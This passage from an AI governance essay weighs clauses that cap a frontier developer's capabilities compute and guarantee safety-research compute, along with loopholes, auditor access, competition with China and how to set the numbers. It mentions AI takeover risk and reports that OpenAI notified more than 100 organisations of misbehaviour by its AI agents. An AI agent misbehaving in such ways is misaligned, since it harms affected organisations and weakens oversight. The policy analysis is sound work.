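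Under the spending clause, the developer can release the model tomorrow without breaking its promise. The clause does partly protect the safety team from losing its chips in the rush to catch up. If the developer halved safety research to 10 units a week for a 13-week quarter, it would fall 130 units short and owe an extra 260 in the next quarter, raising safety research to 40 units a week. The developer might well accept this if it expected the race to be over by then.

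The outcome clause blocks the model, and if the rival keeps its release schedule, the developer goes from eight weeks behind to twenty. But the developer can still put 60 units a week into capabilities research. It could train a slightly different model and argue that the new one falls below the threshold, or rent the rival's model and use it for the research that its own model isn't allowed to do. The clause doesn't give the people building the safeguards more than their usual 5 units.

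The combined clause closes the loophole involving the rival's model and gives safety research another 15 units. By Tadepalli's formula, the cut in capabilities compute slows capabilities research by 13 percent if labour stays the same, so the developer loses about a week and a half of progress over the twelve weeks. With no careless rival, the limit of 20 units would slow it by 37 percent, a loss of nearly four and a half weeks. A developer that is behind can therefore slow down less but must keep the same safeguards, whereas OpenAI's framework allows it to lower them.

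The developer could abuse the relief, since it has a reason to persuade the assessor that the rival's model is comparable. But if both companies adopt and follow the clause, neither can release a dangerous model without safeguards, so neither gives the other grounds for relief.

More compute may not speed up the safeguards. If the delay comes from hiring security engineers, the extra 15 units will go to whatever safety experiments are easiest to run. The assessor should be able to waive the higher share in that case while keeping the limit on capabilities research.

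Access is another weak point. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary, so a company could narrow it just when an audit was about to constrain training. The wording "cannot rule out" helps because an assessor who loses access can't rule anything out, which triggers the developer's duties. That only works while the promise is binding. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies include their compute disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. If a developer put the whole clause there, breaking it would also break state law.

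### Rivals at home and in China

One objection is that a company that slows down loses ground to one that doesn't. A law that applies to every American developer removes this problem within the United States. For a company acting alone, Amodei argues that good practices attract staff and that rivals then copy those practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always take more interest after hearing it from a few people. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting. Rivals may copy a practice such as publishing a risk report, but they are much less likely to follow a company that gives up half of its research compute.

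Chinese developers are harder to bind, because American law doesn't apply in China. US politicians of both parties argue against falling behind China. Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to "outrace them in innovation" instead of adopting European-style regulation, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere".

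The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. Anthropic also says Chinese labs lack compute and keep up partly by copying American models on a large scale, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this. If they are right, slowing the American frontier would slow China too. The AI Futures Project adds that the US could speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

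Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover unless governments use the time to agree on something more durable. If the US adopted the limit alone, it might use up most of its lead on a delay that the limit's advocates consider insufficient without an international agreement. The case for a limit in one country therefore depends largely on the chance that it leads to one in both.

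*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) offers a stronger reply, that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The table applies different limits to those ratios and assumes that China uses half its compute for capabilities research.

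| Limit on American capabilities research | US research compute, relative to China's | A leading US lab's, relative to a Chinese lab's |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of compute | 3.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 15% of compute | 2.7 times | About equal |
| 5% of compute | 0.9 times | About a third |

The compute advantage makes a limit of 15 or 20 percent look workable, but it would not make the 5 percent left by the AI Futures Project's minimum shares workable for long. Comparing labs is probably fairer than comparing countries, because American companies don't share most of their research. Parrack considers whether China might pool its compute when the US can't, and whether export controls on chips might fail. Either would weaken the argument considerably.

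Racing also causes its own problems. Parrack notes that forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its AI agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. It would also give companies time to secure their models, and a lead is worth little if a spy can copy the model overnight. These points support using some of the lead to improve security, whatever one thinks of the larger danger.

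### Freezing a bad number

All these rules contain numbers that could be badly wrong, and a wrong number in a law may last for years. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that a new pacing law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, and doubted that existing emergency powers would support one, since Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to make factories produce more and a pacing rule would make data centres do less. Another reader replied that Congress passed bills within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at the start of the Covid pandemic. Both could be right. A law written within days of an accident could contain an untested number, and changing it might take years.

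The AI Futures Project recommends that government and companies test the numbers first by piloting a safety share of roughly 5 to 20 percent now, partly to work out how much of the research they must publish. A company can also try a clause like the ones above without waiting for Congress.

A law could then fix the method of adjustment and let the numbers change. If the share were tied to the ECI, the law would have to name a version of the index, because new results can change old models' scores. An expiry date would force legislators to review the numbers, but it would also give companies a date to wait for. A safer rule would return the share to a stated default, such as 10 percent, if the government failed to set a new one in time.
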